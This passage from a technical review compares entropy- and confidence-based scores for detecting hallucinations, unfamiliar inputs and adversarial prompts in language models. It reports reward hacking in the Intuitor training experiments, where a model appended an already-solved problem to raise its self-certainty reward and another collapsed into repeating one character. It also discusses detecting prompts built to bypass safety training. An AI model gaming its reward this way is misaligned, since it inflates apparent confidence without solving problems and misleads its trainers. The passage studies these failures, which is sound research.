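CES beat length-normalised entropy in ten of these 16 comparisons, but only by about 0.005 on average. The standard deviations of the individual AUROCs are between 0.02 and 0.06, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The unsupervised version of CES beat every other single-pass score in 43 of the 80 experiments overall.

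The paper also leaves unclear which average CES improved on. It lists perplexity and length-normalised entropy as separate baselines, but their AUROCs are identical to three decimals in all 16 comparisons. Mean surprisal and mean token entropy would hardly ever rank 500 answers so similarly, so both baselines were probably computed from the same quantity.

CES compares more favourably with methods that use repeated sampling. Among 17 methods, it had an average rank of 6.29, close to the best of 6.16, and it wasn't significantly worse than semantic entropy or kernel language entropy. Semantic entropy did worse than the plain average on both models in the table, which contradicts the benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues. The gap was largest on school mathematics problems, where semantic entropy was close to chance on both models. One possible reason is that two long solutions with the same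 final number may not count as entailing each other if their intermediate steps differ.

The AUROCs of CES may be slightly too high. Villani and colleagues used the same 500 answers to build the reference distribution and to test the score. They also compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies. The geometric mean of F(mean) and F(maximum) had the best average rank, but part of its small lead may be due to chance, because it was picked as the best of so many.

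The labels add almost nothing. The supervised and unsupervised versions differ by at most 0.002 across the 16 comparisons, and performance held up even when half the reference tokens came from hallucinated answers. This makes CES easier to use, but it also suggests the reference distribution mostly puts the mean and maximum on a common scale and does little to describe what a truthful answer looks like.

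#### Whether the shape of the distribution matters

Villani and colleagues argue that hallucinated answers differ from truthful ones in the shape of their entropy distribution as well as its mean. They compared the pooled token entropies of the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The difference was significant in 72 of the 80 experiments, with a median gap of 0.10. After they subtracted each group's mean, it was significant in all 80.

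This second result is weaker evidence than it seems. Token entropies can't be negative, and many are close to zero. Suppose 60% of the tokens in both groups have almost no entropy, and the group means are 0.30 and 0.35. Subtracting the means moves one cluster to −0.30 and the other to −0.35, which creates a gap of about 0.6 between distributions that matched near zero. The test would then find a large difference in "shape", mostly caused by the subtraction. This would also explain why Villani and colleagues found more significant experiments after removing the difference in means than before.

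#### The error guarantees

Villani and colleagues prove that the error rates of CES fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that an answer's token entropies are independent draws from a single distribution. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true but consider it a fair approximation. For example, entropy may be high at the first token of a name and very low for the rest.

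Both error rates can go to zero only if hallucinated answers have a higher mean entropy than truthful ones and also reach entropies that truthful answers never reach. The second condition is hard to meet, because a truthful answer can contain a token with very high entropy wherever several words would fit.

Even if the assumptions hold, the bound is too loose for answers of normal length. The probability of a false alarm is at most

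exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)²),

where m is the number of tokens, d is the vocabulary size, μ₀ is the mean entropy of truthful answers and μ is the cut-off for the mean. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a cut-off 0.1 nats above the truthful mean, an answer of 100 tokens gets a bound of 98%. To guarantee a false alarm rate of 5%, the answer would need about 17,500 tokens. The experiments limited answers to 128 or 256. The actual false alarm rate may be far lower than the bound, but an operator would have to measure it on real answers.

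The guarantee for the reference distribution is more useful. In the median experiment, about 27% of answers were hallucinated, which leaves about 365 of 500 for the reference. Under the same independence assumption, the chance that the estimated F is off by 0.1 or more anywhere is at most 0.14%.

No version of the score can detect an answer that is wrong but confident. Villani and colleagues note that if a model learned a false statement from its training data, its entropies look the same as they do for a true one. Repeated sampling doesn't help, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. They also warn that CES loses power on answers shorter than ten tokens.

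### Sustained changes and single suspicious tokens

The mean and the maximum both ignore the order of the tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use the order to detect prompts with added text meant to bypass a chat model's safety training. They measure token entropy while the model reads the prompt, before it answers.

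Their baseline is the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that precede every user message. They subtract its median entropy from the entropy at each user token and divide by a measure of its spread, which gives a standardised value Zₜ. Then they keep a running total that can't fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

This method, known as CUSUM, is a standard way to detect changes in a sequence. A prompt's score is the highest value its running total reaches. Suppose two 100-token prompts each have 80 tokens with Z = −0.2 and 20 with Z = 0.8.

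| Position of the 20 high values | Mean | Maximum | Highest running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth token | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The last 20 tokens | 0 | 0.8 | 16 |

In the first prompt, the four low values after each high one bring the total back to zero. In the second, the total keeps growing until the end. The total also shows where the change began, which neither the mean nor the maximum can do.

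On LLaMA-2-7B, the method separated 1,012 adversarial prompts from 1,012 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for the perplexity of the whole prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues had deliberately chosen ordinary prompts with perplexities similar to those of several kinds of adversarial prompt, so perplexity was bound to do badly. A fairer baseline, the highest average surprisal in any short window of tokens, had a best F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the method's running total. Both baselines use surprisal where the method uses entropy, so the improvement may come partly from the token score and partly from how the scores are combined.

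A running total suits anomalies that last many tokens, such as the added text. It is less suited to a wrong date, which may affect only one or two tokens before the entropy returns to normal.

In *SIM*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) score a document by its single most anomalous token instead of averaging over all tokens. They argue that averaging dilutes the evidence because anomalous tokens often make up less than 1% of their data. They use SIM to look for spelling corruption, grammatical errors and negative reviews in existing text, and compute its token scores from the embeddings of BERT, a model that processes text but doesn't generate it. SIM's AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on three sets of documents. Yan and colleagues don't report SIM's results with the mean, so their results don't show how much using the maximum contributed.

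The maximum may also work better for SIM's scores than for entropy. Yan and colleagues train SIM to score normal tokens close to a fixed centre and artificial anomalies far above it, so a normal token should rarely score very high. Language models aren't trained to separate normal tokens from anomalies by entropy, and high entropy is normal wherever the text could continue in many ways.

Another option, TokenSAR, averages surprisal but gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. Vashurin and colleagues found that its PRR was within 0.01 of perplexity's at every output length, so the weighting made practically no difference. SAR, which also compares several sampled answers, reached a PRR of 0.52 on the longest outputs, twice that of perplexity.

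### Why the mean was best in RAINPROOF

In RAINPROOF, the minimum, maximum and standard deviation over the steps did not beat the mean. This is consistent with the argument about dilution, because a foreign language affects most of a sentence, while a factual error may affect only a word or two.

Suppose the entropy of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 0.6 nats. The average over 100 independent tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.06. If an unfamiliar input raises the entropy of every token by 0.3 nats, the average rises by 0.3, or five standard deviations. The maximum also rises by 0.3, but this is hard to notice because the maximum depends on a single token and varies much more between normal sentences. If only two tokens rise from 0.2 to 3.0 nats each, the average rises by 0.056, which is less than one standard deviation, while the maximum may be well outside its usual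 range.

The mean has the same advantage over the maximum when an unfamiliar input lowers entropy throughout a sentence, as copying does. The maximum can't reliably detect this drop, because one uncertain token is enough to keep it high.

The maximum divergence from uniform is close to its upper limit for both normal and unfamiliar sentences, because nearly every sentence contains at least one token that the model can predict with near certainty, such as the second half of a common word. The minimum divergence corresponds to the most uncertain token, so it is the one to compare with the maximum entropy in CES, and it would be worth testing on wrong answers.

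## Reasoning models: the same divergence used as a confidence score

A reasoning model writes out a long solution, called a trace, before it answers. Operators often sample many traces for one question and choose the most frequent final answer. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) instead chooses the answer whose next-token distributions are furthest from uniform on average. This method treats high divergence from uniform as a good sign, while RAINPROOF's decision rule treats it as a sign of unfamiliar input.

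Both rules can be right because Kang and colleagues rank several answers to one question, while an OOD detector ranks different inputs. A translation model that copies a Catalan sentence can produce very peaked distributions, and so can a model that solves an equation correctly. The two methods also compute the divergence in different directions.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Self-certainty is the average over all steps of

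KL(u‖p) = Σ (1/n) log((1/n) / pᵢ) = −log n − (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n,

where u is the uniform distribution over n tokens. Every token has the same weight, 1/n, however unlikely it is. In KL(p‖u), which equals log n minus the token entropy, each token's weight is its own probability, so unlikely tokens hardly matter. The next table compares the two for a vocabulary of four tokens, in nats.

| Next-token distribution p | Token entropy | KL(p‖u) | KL(u‖p) |
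|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.168 | 1.219 | 2.08 |
| (0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 0.136 | 1.250 | 4.10 |
| (0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 0.695 | 0.691 | 3.57 |

The first two distributions have nearly the same entropy, but the second has about twice the self-certainty because two of its tokens are a hundred times less likely. The third splits most of its probability between two tokens, yet its self-certainty is still well above the first's. A model can therefore have high self-certainty without favoring a single token, as long as it gives most of the vocabulary very low probability.

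Writing the formula in terms of the logits shows what the score measures. If ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, then

KL(u‖p) = log(exp ℓ₁ + … + exp ℓₙ) − (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / n − log n.

The first term is the negative of the energy score at temperature 1 from the RAINPROOF comparison. Self-certainty therefore measures how far the highest logits are above the average logit.

KL(u‖p) has no upper limit, whereas KL(p‖u) can't exceed log n. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the model has to work out the cost of 16 glasses when each costs $5 but every second one is sold at 60% of that price. A correct solution, $64, has a self-certainty of 17.81. A wrong one, which prices each glass at 60% of the one before and arrives at $12.50, has 17.13. A value of 17.81 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 54 million times smaller than under a uniform distribution.

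### Choosing among sampled answers

Kang and colleagues first compared self-certainty with perplexity, entropy and two other measures. They sampled 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a mathematics benchmark newer than the model, and used each measure to pick one answer from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Self-certainty kept improving up to 64 answers, while the other measures levelled off or got worse after 16.

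Length may explain part of this. Every measure except self-certainty tended to give longer answers higher confidence. Perplexity also gave higher confidence to outputs with no usable answer, many of which repeated themselves or stopped early. These outputs can't account for the decline, because Kang and colleagues excluded them here.

They then compared self-certainty with majority voting on four benchmarks. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and CRUXEval-O asks for the output of short Python programs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column also includes results with eight samples.

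| Method | LiveBench-Math, 32 samples | GSM8K, 64 | MATH, 64 | CRUXEval-O, 64 | Average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 17.66 | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 | 47.94 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 | 52.71 |
| Majority voting | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 | 56.15 |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 | 56.51 |

Self-certainty is clearly better than taking the first usable answer, but it gains only a little over half as much as majority voting, which ignores the probabilities. A single answer with an unusually high score can be selected even if all the others disagree with it.

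Borda voting combines self-certainty with majority voting. It ranks the N samples by self-certainty and gives the sample at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. With p = 0 this is majority voting, and with a very large p the top-ranked sample's answer always wins. Suppose six samples, from most to least certain, give the answers A, B, B, C, C and C. With p = 1 their votes are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so B wins with 9 against 6 each for A and C. Self-certainty alone would choose A, and majority voting would choose C.

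Borda voting beat majority voting by an average of 0.36 percentage points. Kang and colleagues compared several values of p on the same benchmarks, so part of this gain may come from picking the best p. With p = 2, the average was 55.67%, below that of majority voting.

The result was similar for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in a single trial on medium-difficulty MATH problems. With 64 samples, self-certainty reached 84.1% accuracy, majority voting 87.6% and Borda voting 88.1%. Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible, as in code generation, because two correct programs rarely have identical text. On the code-writing benchmark LiveCodeBench, self-certainty chose better programs than greedy decoding produced.

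Kang and colleagues also replaced the uniform distribution with the token frequencies of the model's answers to MATH training questions. With 64 samples, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 56.8% on MATH but fell from 88.6% to 86.4% on GSM8K. As with the reference set in RAINPROOF, a reference fitted to one kind of text can work poorly on another, even when both are mathematics.

### Averages over windows

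A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a short breakdown hardly changes its average. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore average over windows. Their method, DeepConf, can score a trace in several ways:

- the lowest average in any window of 2,048 tokens;
- the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages;
- the average over the end of the trace, either the last 2,048 tokens or the last 10%.

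DeepConf's token confidence is the negative mean log-probability of the k most likely tokens. Fu and colleagues call its average over a trace self-certainty, but it leaves out almost the whole vocabulary and can rank distributions differently from KL(u‖p). With k = 2, the first distribution in the four-token table scores 2.32 and the second 1.77, while KL(u‖p) ranks the second higher. Token confidence can be computed through an interface that returns only the top probabilities, and their sample code requests 20.

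#### Accuracy

Fu and colleagues tested five open reasoning models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on problems from four mathematics competitions, including HMMT, a tournament for school students. They also tested three of the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In each run they drew 512 traces per question from a stored pool of 4,096, kept the 10% or 90% with the highest confidence, and weighted each remaining trace's vote by its confidence. The next table gives accuracy when they kept 10%, or about 51 traces.

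| Score used to select traces | Average of 23 tests | DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority of all 512) | 83.0% | 69.6% | 92.9% |
| First 10% of tokens | 81.9% | 69.1% | 90.6% |
| Whole-trace average | 83.9% | 84.3% | 80.3% |
| Lowest window | 84.4% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
| Last 10% of tokens | 84.6% | 84.0% | 87.4% |

Confidence at the start of a reasoning trace is a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the setup, paraphrase and planning that fill the early tokens. Confidence at the end of a trace was the best predictor on average.

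The evidence that windows beat the whole-trace average is weaker than the 0.5-point gap suggests. The lowest window's entire lead comes from GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, where the whole-trace average scored 12.6 points below majority voting. Without that test, the lowest window and the whole-trace average both score 84.1% on average, while the last 10% of tokens still leads by about 0.4 points. Windows may still be the safer choice, since a 12.6-point loss would be serious.

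Filtering can fail this badly when the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. Keeping 90% of the traces avoids most of the damage but brings little benefit. Weighting without filtering had almost no effect. Plain majority voting and voting weighted by whole-trace confidence both averaged 83.0%. The weights are probably too similar to change many results. If two traces had values of 17.81 and 17.13, as in the glasses example, the first vote would count only 4% more than the second.

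The best-known result is 99.9% accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, an American school competition with 30 problems, compared with 97.0% for majority voting and 91.8% for a single trace. It came from selecting traces by the confidence of their last 2,048 tokens. The gain over majority voting is about one problem. This version of the method saves no computation, because it generates all 512 traces in full.

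Sampling fewer traces leaves less room for filtering. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question and found that DeepConf's scores changed the results of majority voting only marginally, except when it kept 10% of the traces, or about 13 votes. The paper's own method, NeuralConf, uses how confidence changes over a whole trace and brought modest but consistent gains. Confidence can therefore carry information about individual traces and still change few final answers, because majority voting already gets most of the benefit.

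#### Stopping traces early

DeepConf can also drop a trace before it is finished:

1. Generate 16 complete traces for the question and find the lowest window average of each.
2. Set a threshold that keeps either the top 10% or the top 90% of these traces.
3. Generate further traces, and stop any trace as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
4. Stop sampling when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 traces.

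The table compares accuracy and generated tokens with majority voting over 512 complete traces.

| Model and competition | Majority voting | Top 90% setting | Top 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0%, 56.0% fewer tokens | 97.9%, 84.7% fewer tokens |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0%, 23.5% fewer tokens | 77.6%, 64.4% fewer tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 82.8%, 28.1% fewer tokens | 78.1%, 52.7% fewer tokens |

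Only part of the saving comes from the confidence threshold. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping low-confidence traces cut token use by about 30%. Also stopping once the answers agreed brought the total saving to 67%, and plain majority voting could use a similar rule.

DeepConf's threshold can't be used to recognise unfamiliar questions, because the method resets it for each question. If the model has low confidence in everything it writes about a question, the 16 initial traces get low scores, which lowers the threshold. An OOD detector needs a fixed threshold set on familiar questions.

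### How training changes the scale

A fixed threshold also has to be set for the current version of the model. Reinforcement learning samples answers, scores them and makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a model starts a type of problem with a reliable method in 60% of samples and an unreliable one in 40%. The entropy of that choice is 0.67 nats. If training raises the first share to 95%, the entropy falls to 0.20. The model may apply this learned preference to an unfamiliar problem for which neither method works. The entropy would then be too low for a threshold set before the training to flag the problem.

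In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on MATH with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards the correct ones. This raised the models' average self-certainty on a MATH test set, although the reward did not depend on self-certainty.

Their own method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the reward. For each question, it samples several answers, subtracts the group's mean self-certainty from each answer's, and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive values more likely. Training uses no information about which answers are correct. The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on MATH.

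| Training | GSM8K | MATH test set | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Intuitor came close to GRPO on mathematics and did better on code. This is good evidence that self-certainty is related to correctness at the start of training. The relation may not last, because a model trained to raise its self-certainty may learn to do so without solving more problems.

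Zhao and colleagues saw this happen when a fixed copy of the original model computed the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the trained model began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the reward, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model scored its own answers, so that the scorer was updated too. Maximising self-certainty directly, without comparing answers within a group, also caused collapse.

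Entropy was a worse reward than self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low average token entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating the same character in response to every prompt, which earns nearly the highest possible reward. The larger Qwen2.5-3B at first did as well with this reward as with self-certainty, but its performance then declined steadily as its answers grew longer. Rewarding length-normalised log-likelihood also led to overlong answers and unstable training.

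Zhao and colleagues tested whether self-certainty still indicated correctness after training by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers on the MATH test set. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, whose statistic equals the AUROC when divided by the number of pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers scored higher after both kinds of training, and the separation was greatest after Intuitor, so optimising self-certainty did not stop it from indicating correctness in this case.

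The test has two limits for an operator who wants to detect unfamiliar questions. The problems came from the same collection as the training data, so they were familiar. The comparison also pools easy and hard problems, and answers to easy ones may be both more self-certain and more often correct. The score could then separate correct from incorrect answers partly by difficulty, and be worse at telling them apart when they answer the same question.

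### Unfamiliar mathematical problems

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) directly tested OOD detection in mathematics in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL on 360 problems from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and used the other 240 as in-distribution test inputs. The near-OOD inputs came from five other sets of word problems, including GSM8K. The far-OOD inputs were MATH problems in algebra, geometry, counting and probability, number theory, and precalculus.

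Wang and colleagues expected distances between embeddings to work badly on mathematical problems, although they are very effective in summarisation. Different problems can have the same answer, and the answers use the same few digits and symbols. On average, 98.9% of the output tokens in their mathematical tasks repeated an earlier one, compared with 66.4% in translation and 63.2% in summarisation. Embeddings of the questions can also be misleading. One embedding model placed "2+3+4=?" closer to a product of powers of x and y than to "8-0+9=?".

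Their detector, the TV score, follows the answer through the model's layers instead of looking only at the last one:

1. At each layer, average the hidden states over the output tokens.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of this average from those of normal problems at the same layer.
3. Take the absolute change in distance from each layer to the next, and average these changes.

If the distances at four successive layers are 10, 12, 11 and 11, the changes are 2, 1 and 0, and the score is their average, 1. With distances of 10, 16, 9 and 15, the score is 6.3. In Llama2-7B, embeddings of normal problems stabilized in the later layers, while those of unfamiliar problems kept changing.

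The table gives AUROC and the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate.

| Detector | Llama2-7B, far | Llama2-7B, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.89 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.76 |
| Perplexity | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Dropout | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.52 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.64 / 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.83 / 0.53 |
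| Mahalanobis, output | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.65 |
| TV score | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.93 / 0.28 | 0.93 / 0.24 | 0.95 / 0.14 |

Perplexity was the best of the older detectors for Llama2-7B on far-OOD problems, but catching 95% of them would have meant flagging 53% of normal problems too. On other word problems it was little better than chance. The baselines don't include average token entropy or self-certainty. Perplexity is the baseline most similar to both, but it can differ considerably from entropy, as it did in summarisation.

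These results may not carry over to current reasoning models. Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL learned from a few hundred simple problems, while the models in DeepConf write traces of thousands of tokens. The OOD sets are also now common training data. Zhao and colleagues trained on MATH, for example, so a detector that flagged MATH problems as unfamiliar to their models would be wrong.

Difficulty also complicates the results, because Wang and colleagues accepted a dataset as OOD if it exceeded the original model's abilities. A detector could therefore do well by recognising hard problems, whether or not they were unlike the training data. The TV score was only weakly related to whether an answer was correct, so it may be of limited use to an operator who wants warnings about hard problems. For Llama2-7B on the far-OOD sets, its Kendall's τ with correctness was 0.16, compared with 0.05 for perplexity.
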